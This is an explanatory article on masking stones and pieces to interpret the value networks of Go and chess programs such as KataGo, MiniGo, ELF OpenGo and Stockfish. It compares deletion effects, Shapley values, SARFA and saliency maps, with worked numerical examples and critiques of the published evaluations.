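# Masking stones to interpret the value network of a Go program

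## Go positions, value networks and masked boards

The value network of a Go program is a neural network that takes a board position and estimates how likely each side is to win, but it doesn't explain its estimate. Go programs now beat the strongest human players, so players and researchers want to know which stones the estimate depends on. One way to find out is masking, which means removing some stones from the board, running the network on what remains and measuring how much the estimate changes. Masking needs only the network's outputs. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of Go and game theory.

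### Stones, groups and territory

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. The board starts empty and Black moves first, but in handicap games under the rules of the American Go Association (1991), Black begins with extra stones and White moves first. A stone never moves once placed, though the opponent may capture it.

A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along a line of the grid; diagonals don't count. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. Connected stones of the same colour form a chain and share their liberties, so two neighbouring stones in the middle have six between them. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, they capture the whole chain and remove it from the board.

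A chain that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured. Most rules forbid self-capture, so a player may not fill the last liberty of their own chain unless the move captures enemy stones. Suppose Black has surrounded a white chain with only one eye. Black can fill the outside liberties and then play in the eye. That last stone has no liberties of its own, but the move is legal because it fills White's last liberty and captures the chain. If the chain has two eyes, Black would have to fill both, and the first of those moves would be a self-capture that takes nothing. The British Go Association's *How to Play* uses the same argument to explain why two eyes make stones safe.

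A group is one or more chains that players treat as living or dying together, often because the opponent can't stop them from connecting. Usage varies, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) uses "group" for a single chain. A group is alive if it can get two eyes whatever the opponent does. It is dead if it can't get them even by moving first, except in standoffs where neither side can safely attack.

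Unsettled groups are in between, and whether they live or die depends on who plays first. For example, a completely surrounded white group might have three empty points in a row inside it. If White plays on the middle point, the points on either side become separate eyes and the group lives. If Black plays there first, White can no longer make two eyes and the group dies.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. According to a footnote in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), Wu's program KataGo gives each side one point for every intersection its stones occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus, the komi, of typically 7.5 points for playing second. The empty intersections that a side surrounds are its territory. The half point rules out ties. If all 361 intersections go to one side or the other, Black needs 185 of them to win.

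### What the network learns to predict

Researchers have run some of the most detailed masking experiments on KataGo, an open-source Go program. Its policy output and value output come from the same neural network. The policy output gives a probability to each possible next move, and the value output gives the probabilities of winning and losing for the player whose turn it is. "Value network" here means the value output and the layers that feed it.

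Most of those layers combine information from small patches of the board, 5-by-5 at the start and 3-by-3 after that, so information spreads outwards layer by layer. Two or three blocks of layers also compute averages and maxima over the whole board and pass them back to every point, and the network computes its value output from board-wide averages. The network can therefore use both local shapes and whole-board facts, such as which side has more stones.

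KataGo learns to evaluate positions by playing against itself, starting from random play, without human judgements of good and bad positions. Training adjusts the value output to predict, from positions in those games, which player won. The penalty for each position is proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Before scaling, the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave the eventual winner a 90% chance, and about 2.3 if it gave a 10% chance. The improved network plays the next batch of games if it first wins at least 100 of 200 test games against its predecessor. Wu's main run lasted 19 days and produced 4.2 million games, which yielded about 241 million training samples.

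The estimate is therefore a forecast of how games between copies of KataGo turn out from positions like the one on the board, not of the result under perfect play. The network learns it from limited evidence, since each game supplies a single win-or-loss label for all its positions.

When KataGo actually plays, it doesn't rely on this first judgement alone. It runs a search, which explores possible continuations and puts the positions it reaches through the network. At each step down the tree of moves, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

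$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average assessment of the positions already examined after move $c$, $P(c)$ is the move's probability from the policy output, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has chosen it. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy output rates highly but the search has rarely tried. During training, the policy output learns to match how the search divided its visits among the moves.

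Search can correct a value network's mistakes. If the network evaluates a dead group as alive, searching a few moves ahead may reveal the killing move. A masking experiment on the value network alone does not capture that correction. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) deliberately excluded the policy output and the search to keep the explanation simple. Their results describe the network's initial evaluation, but the program's eventual move may also depend heavily on the parts they excluded.

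KataGo also predicts an ownership map, which shows who will end up with each point of the board. In training, the target for a point is 1 for the side that finally owns it and 0 for the other side, or 0.5 for each if they share it. Cerioli and colleagues use a scale from -1 to +1 for the map. Wu added it because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board decided the result, whereas an error in the ownership map appears in the region that the network misjudged. He also trained a version without the ownership and score predictions, and estimated that the full system reached the same strength about 1.65 times as fast.

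According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the ownership output isn't used to choose moves, only to speed up training. Researchers studying the network can also use it to see where on the board a prediction has changed.

### Why log-odds

Most of the arithmetic of masking uses a transformed version of the win probability. Zhou and colleagues define the advantage score of a position $x$ as

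$$v(x) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the network's probability that White wins. The fraction is the odds of a White win, so $v$ is the log-odds. With natural logarithms the scale runs like this:

| Probability that White wins | Advantage score |
|---|---|
| 1% | about -4.6 |
| 27% | about -1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | about 1 |
| 95% | about 3 |
| 99% | about 4.6 |

Changing sides only changes the sign, which is handy when a program reports the chances of whichever player moves next.

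The main advantage of measuring effects in log-odds is that any sum of them corresponds to a possible probability, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Adding percentage points can give an impossible result, such as 140% when three stones each raise White's chances by 30 points from an even position.

Percentage points also make the same push look different in different games. A stone worth one unit of log-odds takes White from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to about 98%. The log-odds are close to what the network computes internally, too: the value output produces raw numbers for a win and for a loss before it converts them to probabilities, and the log-odds are the difference between the two. (KataGo has a third outcome, "no result", for endless repetitions under some rules. Leaving that aside, the equality is exact.)

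A drawback is that the scale stretches near certainty, so a large change in $v$ may reflect only a small change in the expected result. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning changes $v$ by 2.3, slightly more than going from 50% to 90%, although a player would consider the game won at either 99% or 99.9%.

### Masked positions

A masking experiment studies a chosen set $N$ of stones, numbered from 1 to $n$. Any other stones on the board are background stones, which stay in place throughout. A masked position keeps a subset $T$ of the chosen stones and removes the rest of $N$. The advantage score of that position is $v(T)$.

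Two scores come up constantly: $v(N)$, the score of the original position, and $v(\emptyset)$, where $\emptyset$ is the empty set, the score with every chosen stone removed. The second board still holds all the background stones, usually many of them, and every effect in the experiment is conditional on them. For example, a white stone may look worthless because a background stone next to it serves the same purpose.

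Each chosen stone is either present or absent, so there are $2^n$ masked positions: four for two stones, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. Exact studies therefore use only a handful of stones. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) uses the same scheme, but with $S$ denoting the stones that stay. The analyst creates these boards by editing the position, without reaching them by legal moves or playing them out. How sensibly a network can judge a board that no real game would produce is a separate problem.

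### Deletion effects and Shapley values

The simplest measurement takes one stone away. The deletion effect of stone $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

that is, the score of the full position minus the score without that stone. A positive number means that the stone's presence raises White's score. White stones would normally come out positive and black ones negative, though nothing in the definition guarantees it.

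Deletion effects need only $n+1$ runs of the network, but they can understate the importance of stones that serve the same purpose. For example, a white group may need one more eye, which either of two white stones some distance apart would secure. Removing either stone alone hardly changes the score, because the other still saves the group. Both deletion effects are therefore near zero, even though removing both stones kills the group.

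The Shapley value deals with this by measuring a stone's contribution in company of every size. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to share out credit among participants in a joint effort. Imagine putting the chosen stones onto the board one at a time, in some order, over the fixed background. Each stone changes the score by some amount at the moment it goes down. The Shapley value of a stone is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula,

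$$\phi(i) = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change when stone $i$ is added to the stones in $T$, and $|T|$ is the number of stones in $T$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those stones come before $i$. There are $|T|!$ ways to arrange the stones before $i$, $(n-|T|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $n!$ orders altogether. These orders are unrelated to the order of moves in the game.

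With two stones the sum is short enough to do by hand. Take two white stones, A and B, and suppose that the network gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

- neither stone present: 0, an even game
- only A: 1
- only B: 0
- both: 3

| Order | Change when A goes down | Change when B goes down |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 - 0 = 1 | 3 - 1 = 2 |
| B, then A | 3 - 0 = 3 | 0 - 0 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |

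The Shapley values add up to 3, the difference in score between the full board and the board without either stone. The deletion effects are 3 for A and 2 for B, a total of 5, because they count the stones' joint effect twice. In the earlier case, where either stone can save the group, the score is 0 with neither stone and 3 with one or both. The deletion effects there are both zero, and the Shapley values are 1.5 each.

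Voting gives the same result. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes three parties with 49, 49 and 2 representatives. Any two form a majority, so all three have the same Shapley value despite their different sizes. If all three vote together, removing any one party still leaves a majority, so its deletion effect is zero.

A stone's deletion effect and its Shapley value are more closely related than the examples suggest. The deletion effect is the term in the Shapley sum for which every other stone is already on the board, and it has a weight of $1/n$. With ten stones, the other nine tenths of the weight falls on boards that lack at least one further stone, so the Shapley value depends much more than the deletion effect does on how the network evaluates positions with stones missing.

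Zheng and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the only measure of its kind that satisfies five standard conditions. Three of these are that the values of all the stones add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, that a stone which never changes the score gets zero, and that two stones with identical effects get equal values. None of the five conditions separates the effect a stone has alone from the effect it has only in combination with others, so researchers break the score down further into AND and OR interactions.

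### What a changed prediction might mean

In the earlier white group with three points in a row inside it, a white stone on the middle point gives the group two eyes, so it is alive. Suppose that deleting this stone lowers White's advantage score from 3 to 0.

The network may have recognised a group that needs that stone to live. But White is now also one stone short, as if White had passed at some point in the game, and a network that did little more than compare how many stones each side has would lower its estimate too. The network may instead have learned that this particular arrangement of stones tends to go with winning, without keeping track of eyes or of the group as a unit. The stone might also matter mostly for a neighbouring fight.

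Deleting the stone also changes the position itself. If it is White's turn, White can use the move to put the stone back and the group lives, but if it is Black's turn, Black takes the middle point and the group dies. A perfect evaluator would change its evaluation by different amounts in the two cases, so part of any deletion effect comes from the game itself and would appear in any competent evaluator.

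When removing a stone changes the prediction, the experiments have to determine whether the change comes from the network's treatment of a local group of stones or from something else that the removal disturbed. A single deletion can't settle this, but comparing the effects of different stones, removing them in combination, and checking where the ownership map shifts can each narrow the possibilities.

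## Removing one piece at a time: MiniGo and chess engines

The simplest way to use masking on a whole board is to measure the deletion effect of every stone. Shading each stone by the size of its effect produces a saliency map. The published methods don't all measure the same thing. On one Go position, one method marks a few stones while another marks nearly all of them.

### From blurred pixels to missing stones

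The method that marks nearly everything comes from video games. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied neural networks that play Atari games from the screen image. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how far the network's outputs moved. (A grey square would have been simpler, but it adds edges and colours that the network might react to.) Like KataGo, these networks have a policy output and a value output, and each gets its own map:

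$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\lVert \pi(s)-\pi(s')\rVert^2,\qquad S_V=\tfrac12\bigl(V(s)-V(s')\bigr)^2$$

Here $s$ is the original screen and $s'$ is the blurred one. $V$ is the value estimate, and $\pi$ is the list of raw policy numbers, one for each possible action. The first formula adds up the squared changes in these numbers over all actions.

They tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained some agents on screens where a few extra pixels gave away an expert's move, and control agents on screens where those pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart from their play, but the maps showed that the first kind relied on the extra pixels. Of 31 students surveyed, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy after watching plain videos, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps. So the method can find a planted dependence, at least one as crude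 as this.

A Go board has nothing to blur, so *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) removes one stone at a time instead and applies the same formulas to MiniGo, an open-source Go player modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo programs. On the puzzle shown in the paper, the resulting map marks almost every stone.

The formulas may explain this. Removing almost any stone changes the value estimate a little, because it affects who is winning. The policy formula counts changes to every move, so a stone also lights up if removing it makes an unrelated move elsewhere on the board more attractive. Squaring also discards the sign, so a stone that helps White looks the same as one that helps Black. How many stones look marked also depends on where the colour scale starts.

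Puri and colleagues treat the crowded map as a failure, which it is if the aim is to explain one move. But it may still accurately show what the value output depends on, since a network whose win prediction depends a little on every stone should produce a crowded map.

### SARFA: explaining a single move

Puri and colleagues' own method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is designed to find the pieces that support the program's chosen move. It uses the program's estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the expected result of playing move $a$ on board $s$. Below, $\hat a$ is the chosen move and $s'$ is the board with one piece removed.

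The first step measures how much the chosen move loses relative to the alternatives. SARFA turns the estimates into shares that add up to 1, and takes the fall in the chosen move's share:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

The second step measures how much the removal changes the relative shares of the other moves. SARFA leaves out the chosen move, computes the shares of the remaining moves on both boards, and compares the two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much distributions differ. $D$ is 0 when they are identical. The penalty term is $K=1/(1+D)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the difference grows.

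The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

In an invented example with three legal moves, the chosen move is worth 2 on the full board and the other two are worth 1 each.

| Piece removed | Chosen move | Other moves | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
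| Y | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Z | 2 | 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Removing X makes every move worse by the same amount, so X scores zero. Y supports only the chosen move. Removing Z leaves the chosen move as good as before but creates a better alternative. The penalty should lower the scores of such pieces, but here it reduces Z's score only slightly from 0.50.

The main chess example in *Explain Your Move* has pieces of all three kinds. White's bishop moves to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen, a move that depends on a white knight. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it ruins White's position whatever White plays. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move attractive. The older methods highlight White's queen or the pawn, while SARFA highlights only pieces involved in the trap.

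In the Go puzzle, Black is to move, and four white stones threaten three black ones in the top left corner. MiniGo starts to surround the four white stones. SARFA marks those four and the black stones already around them, roughly the stones a player would point to. A third method, by Iyer and colleagues, scores each stone only by how far the chosen move's value falls when that stone is removed, and it marks just a few stones. This is one position, and Puri and colleagues judge the three maps by eye.

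The formula also has no scaling factor, so the scores depend on the units of $Q$. If the estimates run from -1 to 1 and there are 250 legal moves, a move rated 1 gets a share of only about 3% when the other 249 are rated -1, and $\Delta p$ can't exceed that.

There is much more evidence from chess. Puri and colleagues gave fifteen puzzles to forty players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000, and showed each puzzle with either no map or one of three kinds of map.

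| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's introduction claims gains of nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time over existing approaches, but neither figure follows from this table. The text also calls the maps of Iyer and colleagues marginally better than no map, although players solved less than half as many puzzles with those maps as with no map. The SARFA result looks substantial, but a map computed for the engine's move hints at the solution, so it can help players without accurately showing how the engine found the move.

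In a second test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the rest with an AUC of 0.92, so a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than an unimportant one 92% of the time. The AUC stayed at 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position. Agreement with experts again tests whether the maps make sense to people. The engine was Stockfish 10, which combines a heuristic evaluation with a deep search, so these tests don't isolate a neural network's first judgement either.

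A larger obstacle for a study of win predictions is that SARFA ignores, by design, any stone that helps all moves equally. A white wall that secures forty points on the far side of the board might decide the game and still score zero. The compact cluster in the MiniGo map therefore can't show that the program's win prediction depends on local groups, because the formula filters out much of what isn't local to the move.

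Puri and colleagues also note that removing pieces can't show the importance of an empty square, which is a problem in Go, where liberties and eyes are empty points, and that it can produce illegal positions. Another limit is that they score each piece separately and ignore dependencies between pieces.

### Testing the stories people tell about maps

Even when a saliency map is accurate, the reader has to supply the explanation. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had done this for game-playing agents. In 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed, they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence. For all 46, the researchers had interpreted the marked areas as what the agent was focusing on, and for 40 they had also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

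Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on Atari agents by changing the game. In Breakout, a player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a gap through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it and score quickly. The maps highlight the gap, which suggests that the agent aims at gaps. If it does, the highlighting should move with the gap. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, the highlighting grew fainter in one direction and stronger in the other. Shifting the ball and paddle too didn't restore the pattern, so the highlighting depended heavily on location.

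The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game. The maps marked the score display, and altering the displayed score made the agent play worse, so the display did matter to the agent. But the marks looked almost the same under alterations that hurt the agent to very different degrees. Over 1,000 frames, the enemies' distance had at most a weak relationship with their saliency, and moving them closer or farther away had practically no effect on it, although the maps had seemed to mark enemies more strongly when they came close.

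Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for generating hypotheses but poor at confirming them. They studied only two Atari games and one type of network, which is a narrow base for a general conclusion. Removing a Go stone also differs from blurring pixels because it changes the state of the game. It resembles what they call a "fat-hand" intervention, one that targets a single factor but disturbs others too, since removing a stone changes both the stone count and the liberties of its neighbours.

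The same kind of test would work in Go. If MiniGo treats the four white stones as a group short of liberties, then the marks should move with the stones when the whole fight is shifted along the edge, and they should weaken when the group is given extra liberties. *Explain Your Move* reports no such test for its Go example.

Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested a value output in Breakthrough, a simpler game in which the first player to get a piece to the far row wins. He trained a network in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, ranked the pieces with several methods, removed the top-ranked piece and let the program finish the game against itself. Among the positions most favourable to the player to move, the win rate fell from 90% to 50% when the piece was chosen by one-at-a-time removal, and to 51% when it was chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model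 to many boards with various pieces missing.

A second test showed differences between the methods. Pálsson took positions four moves before the end, counting both players' moves, and checked how highly each method rated the piece that went on to win. LIME and a sampled version of the Shapley value, which both use boards with several pieces missing, did best. Removing one piece at a time did worst, possibly because a player so close to winning often has a second way to win, so removing the winning piece barely changes the estimate.

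### Piece values in chess engines

Chess players have long assigned values to pieces, and two recent projects compute these values for individual positions. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) estimates each piece's Shapley value using SHAP, a widely used family of methods for this purpose.

Engines report their evaluations in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers favouring White. Spinnato converts a score $s$ into a winning probability:

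$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}},\qquad \beta\approx 0.00368$$

A lead of 100 centipawns becomes a probability of 59%, and 300 becomes 75%. The log-odds of this probability are $\beta s$, so centipawns are already proportional to an advantage score. He uses probabilities because engines represent a forced mate by an arbitrarily large number, which would dominate an average. With probabilities, though, a piece counts for less once the game is nearly decided.

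Both kings always stay on the board, and the calculation starts from the two kings alone, a draw with a value of 0.5. Stockfish 17.1 evaluates the original position for five seconds and each of up to 10,000 altered boards for a tenth of a second. Some altered boards are illegal, for example when the side to move could capture the enemy king. Spinnato then gives the turn to the other player, and if the board is still illegal, he scores it as a draw. These repairs let the calculation continue, but they can distort the values, since a change of turn can decide a chess game.

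Spinnato's examples mostly match chess wisdom. A trapped black rook contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while White's freer rook contributes 0.56 to White's. One white pawn helps Black, because without it White could give checkmate on several of the altered boards. The method can also compare engines. In one position Stockfish values a white rook well above the black queen, while Leela Zero (here a chess engine, not the Go program of that name) rates the two about equally. Spinnato chose the positions to illustrate known themes, so they don't show how often the values would be misleading. He leaves a study with human learners to future work.

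He puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, and a position that size takes around five minutes on a laptop. Fourteen pieces give 16,384 possible boards, and the 30 at the start of a game would give more than a billion. The kings get no value in his method. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* moves a piece to another square instead of removing it, so even a king can have a score. It reports results on a par with existing techniques on 102 puzzles.

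Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, use the plain deletion effect, which is cheap enough to compute by the million. A piece $x$ in position $P$ is worth

$$v_x=E(P)-E(P\setminus x)$$

where $E$ is the evaluation by Stockfish 17 after searching to a depth of 20. They credit the definition to Spinnato, but his values are averages over many boards, and he warns that they don't equal the change from removing a piece. Tang and colleagues applied their formula to 7,656 games between grandmasters from 2023, which gave about 12.3 million piece values from 533,540 positions. A second dataset of similar size covers games by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. They leave out kings and any piece whose removal makes the position illegal. Together with some erratic behaviour by Stockfish, illegal positions cost them about 1% of the values.

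Taking the median for each type of piece, with a pawn as 1, gives a scale to set beside existing ones:

| Source | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Kaufman, grandmaster | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Deletion effects in *PAWN* | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The measured values of knights and bishops match their usual values, but the queen's is barely half of what it should be. Tang and colleagues suspect that the evaluation scale is the cause. Recent versions of Stockfish tie their scores to the chances of a win, draw or loss, and once a player is a bishop down, losing more material changes those chances little. If they are right, the shortfall comes from the units of the output and isn't evidence that Stockfish undervalues queens.

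Tang and colleagues also trained a network to predict these values without running Stockfish. Its average error is about 65 centipawns, compared with 78 for a version given only the piece's type, colour and square, which shows that a piece's value also depends on the rest of the board. These errors measure how closely the network reproduces Stockfish's deletion effects, but not how well those effects explain Stockfish. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats each piece independently, although removing one piece may change the value of the others.

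### Two links that do the same job

That last limitation can hide the most important stones in a Go position, as with the two stones that could each secure a group's missing eye. Suppose that a white group has two links to safety, the stones *a* and *b*, and that a value network gives these scores:

| Links on the board | Advantage score | White's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 88% |
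| only *a* | 2 | 88% |
| only *b* | 2 | 88% |
| neither | -1 | 27% |

Removing either stone alone has an effect of 0, so a map of deletion effects shows neither stone, even though removing both leaves White 3 worse off. SARFA compares the same boards, so it can't detect the pair either, unless removing one stone affects the program's choice of move.

A benchmark made by removing one piece at a time can also miss pieces that matter. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) built an answer key for checkmate positions by removing each piece and asking whether the position was still mate. If either of two pieces is enough to guard an escape square, removing just one leaves the mate intact, so the key omits both. Mücke and Pfahler trained a network that recognised check and checkmate with 99% accuracy, then compared several kinds of saliency map with the key. For checkmates, blanking out one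 input at a time matched the key closely, with a correlation distance of 0.05, where 0 is a perfect match. Gradient-based methods scored between 0.28 and 0.53. Much of this difference arises because they made the key by the same kind of deletion.

Shapley values do pick up the two links, at 1.5 each, just as they did for the two eye-making stones.

But now suppose that White needs both links, so that the score is 2 with both and -1 otherwise. The first stone placed adds nothing and the second adds 3, so the Shapley values are 1.5 each, the same as when either stone is enough. The deletion effect of each stone is 0 when either is enough and 3 when both are needed, so with two stones the two measures together distinguish the cases. Removing stones in pairs would also reveal the spare link, but it would require 4,950 extra boards for a position with 100 stones and would miss the redundancy in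 a group with three interchangeable links. An OR interaction handles such cases by crediting the 3 points to the set of links as a whole.

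## Which stones support a new move: ELF OpenGo

Players often explain a move by its relation to other stones, such as rescuing one chain or cutting two others apart. In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to find such relations in a value network. For each new stone, they mapped how strongly every stone already on the board works together with it. They call this "contextual collaboration", and it includes enemy stones as well as friendly ones.

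The study's title refers to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself, but the network studied comes from ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation. Tian, Ma and colleagues report in *ELF OpenGo* (2019) that an early version won all twenty of its games against four professionals from the world's top thirty, using about 80,000 search steps per move. Ling and colleagues left out the search and the policy output and studied only the value network's initial evaluation.

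They took the network's output before what they describe as its final sigmoid step, so their measurements are in log-odds, like the advantage score.

### Finding the region that matters

A new stone could in principle work with stones anywhere on the board, so the first step is to pick out one region. Ling and colleagues trained "student" networks to reproduce the full network's output as closely as possible from only part of the board. One set of students covers four overlapping 13-by-13 regions, one in each corner of the board. Another covers nine overlapping 10-by-10 regions in a three-by-three pattern.

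The students have the same structure as the full network, except for the output. The four 13-by-13 students share all their parameters, so they amount to one network applied in four places. They receive only the black and white stones of the current position, whereas the full network also receives the previous seven positions. Ling and colleagues don't expect any student to match the full network exactly.

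A further network receives all the regions and gives each one a weight that depends on the position. Training adjusts these weights so that the students' changes add up, as nearly as possible, to the full network's change:

$$\Delta\hat y\approx\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Delta y_i,\qquad s_i=|\alpha_i\,\Delta y_i|$$

Here $\Delta\hat y$ is the change in the full network's output when the new stone is played, $\Delta y_i$ is the change in student $i$'s output, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that student's region. The region with the highest score $s_i$ counts as the most relevant. Ling and colleagues choose one region of each size.

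In an invented example, a new stone halfway up the left side raises the full network's output by 0.9.

| Region | Student's change | Weight | Region score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| Bottom left | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Top right | 0 | any | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | any | 0 |

The top left region accounts for 73% of the total, so the method chooses it.

The zeros in the table come from the design. A student whose region doesn't contain the new stone receives the same input before and after the move, so its output can't change. On a 19-by-19 board, 144 of the 361 points lie in only one of the four 13-by-13 regions. These points form a 6-by-6 block in each corner, where most games begin. For a move on any of them, the method will choose the surrounding corner regardless of the value network's output.

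The weights cause another problem because the network that sets them receives the whole board. A ladder is a chase that can run from one corner to the opposite corner, and Tian and colleagues note that its outcome often depends on stones far from where it starts. Suppose a distant stone makes a ladder work. The student for the starting corner doesn't receive that stone, but the weighting network does, and it can raise the corner's weight to match the full network. The method then records a long-range effect as a local one.

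The weights can also hide a student's errors. Suppose only one region contains the new stone, and its student's output rises by 0.2 while the full network's output falls by 0.4. A weight of -2 makes the student's weighted change match the full network's, and the region gets a score of 0.4, although the student's output moved in the wrong direction. The paper mentions no limit on the weights that would prevent this. It also gives no figure for how closely the weighted students reproduce the full network's changes on positions outside the training data.

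### From the region to single stones

The second step traces the new stone's effect through the layers of a network to find the stones that share in it. It starts by giving the network's output a credit of 1 and then passes this credit backwards, layer by layer, towards the board. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs $x_j$ by weights $w_j$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$ to get its own value $o$. If the unit holds credit $C_o$, the input $x_j$ receives

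$$C_{o\to x_j}=C_o\,\frac{x_jw_j}{o+\max\{-b,0\}}$$

Each input gets credit in proportion to what it added to the unit's value. If two inputs add 4 and 2 and the constant is -1, the unit's value is 5 and the denominator is 6, so the inputs get two thirds and one third of the credit. If the constant is +2 instead, the value is 8. The inputs get a half and a quarter, and the last quarter drops out because it belongs to the constant. A unit with a value of zero or less passes no credit back, since the next step in the network turns negative values into zero.

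So far this only divides up the whole output. To isolate the new stone, Ling and colleagues compare each unit's value with and without that stone, and keep credit in proportion to the relative change. If the value is 5 with the stone and 2 without it, the change is 3, so the unit keeps 60% of its credit. The method passes this reduced credit back to the board, and the amount that reaches another stone is that stone's collaboration with the new one. (The paper's text swaps the symbols for the two values, apparently by mistake.)

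They repeat the calculation from the first, third, fifth and seventh convolutional layers, which combine information from small patches, and add up the results. They do this for the full network and for the two students whose regions they chose, then put the three maps on a common scale and add them to get the collaboration map.

A collaboration score doesn't require two stones to have a joint effect. Suppose a unit adds 2 for the new stone and 1 for an older one. The older stone gets credit because both feed the same unit, but each would have the same effect on that unit if the other were absent. The rule also treats some changes inconsistently. If the new stone lowers a unit's value from 5 to 0.1, the method registers a large change, but if the value falls from 5 to 0, the unit drops out of the calculation. The calculation could therefore miss a new stone's effect on that unit even when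 the stone completely switches off the network's response to an enemy shape.

### A position with the players' explanations

For one position in the paper, Go players explained why five stones have high values on the map after Black plays a new stone. Coordinates run from 0 to 18.

| Stone | The players' explanation |
|---|---|
| Black at (7, 2) | The new stone helps it escape from the surrounding white stones |
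| White at (7, 4) | The new stone is about to capture it |
| Black at (8, 4) | It helps the new stone make that capture |
| Black at (8, 6) | With the new stone it breaks out of White's area and links up with black stones at the top |
| White at (7, 7) | White can now escape from it only to the right |

All five fit into a strip two points wide and six points long. The players' explanations are the kind they might give in a lesson, but they were explaining stones that the map had already marked. Atrey and colleagues found the same problem with saliency maps. If the black stone at (8, 4) matters because it helps with the capture, removing it should change how much the new stone changes the full network's evaluation. This would be easy to test with four boards, with and without each of the two stones, but Ling and colleagues report no such test.

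The signs of the scores are even harder to check. A white stone with a negative score lowers Black's chances, as one would expect. When a white stone has a positive score, Ling and colleagues suggest that it may be badly placed, because both sides have about the same number of stones and a weak stone here means a missed opportunity elsewhere. Players do reason this way about wasted moves, but with this explanation no result would count against the map. The published maps show only the size of each score, not its sign.

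### How far the players agreed

To evaluate the maps, Ling and colleagues asked four-dan players, who are skilled but not necessarily professional, to label how strongly each stone was connected with the new move, regardless of whether the connection was friendly or hostile. They scaled the labels and the map scores so that each set added up to 1, then compared them using the Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. The similarity was 0.3633.

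The paper doesn't give the formula. The usual version for distributions takes the smaller of the two values for each stone, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger values. By that definition, a similarity of 0.3633 means the players' weights and the maps' weights overlap by about 53%.

The paper doesn't report how an uninformative map would score, so we can't judge whether that similarity is good. Suppose there are four stones and the players give them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A map that marks all four equally has a similarity of 0.67. If there are a hundred stones, and the players mark ten equally and ignore the rest, a map that marks all hundred equally has a similarity of 0.05. A map that marks the stones nearest to the new move would be a better comparison, since players also tend to look there first.

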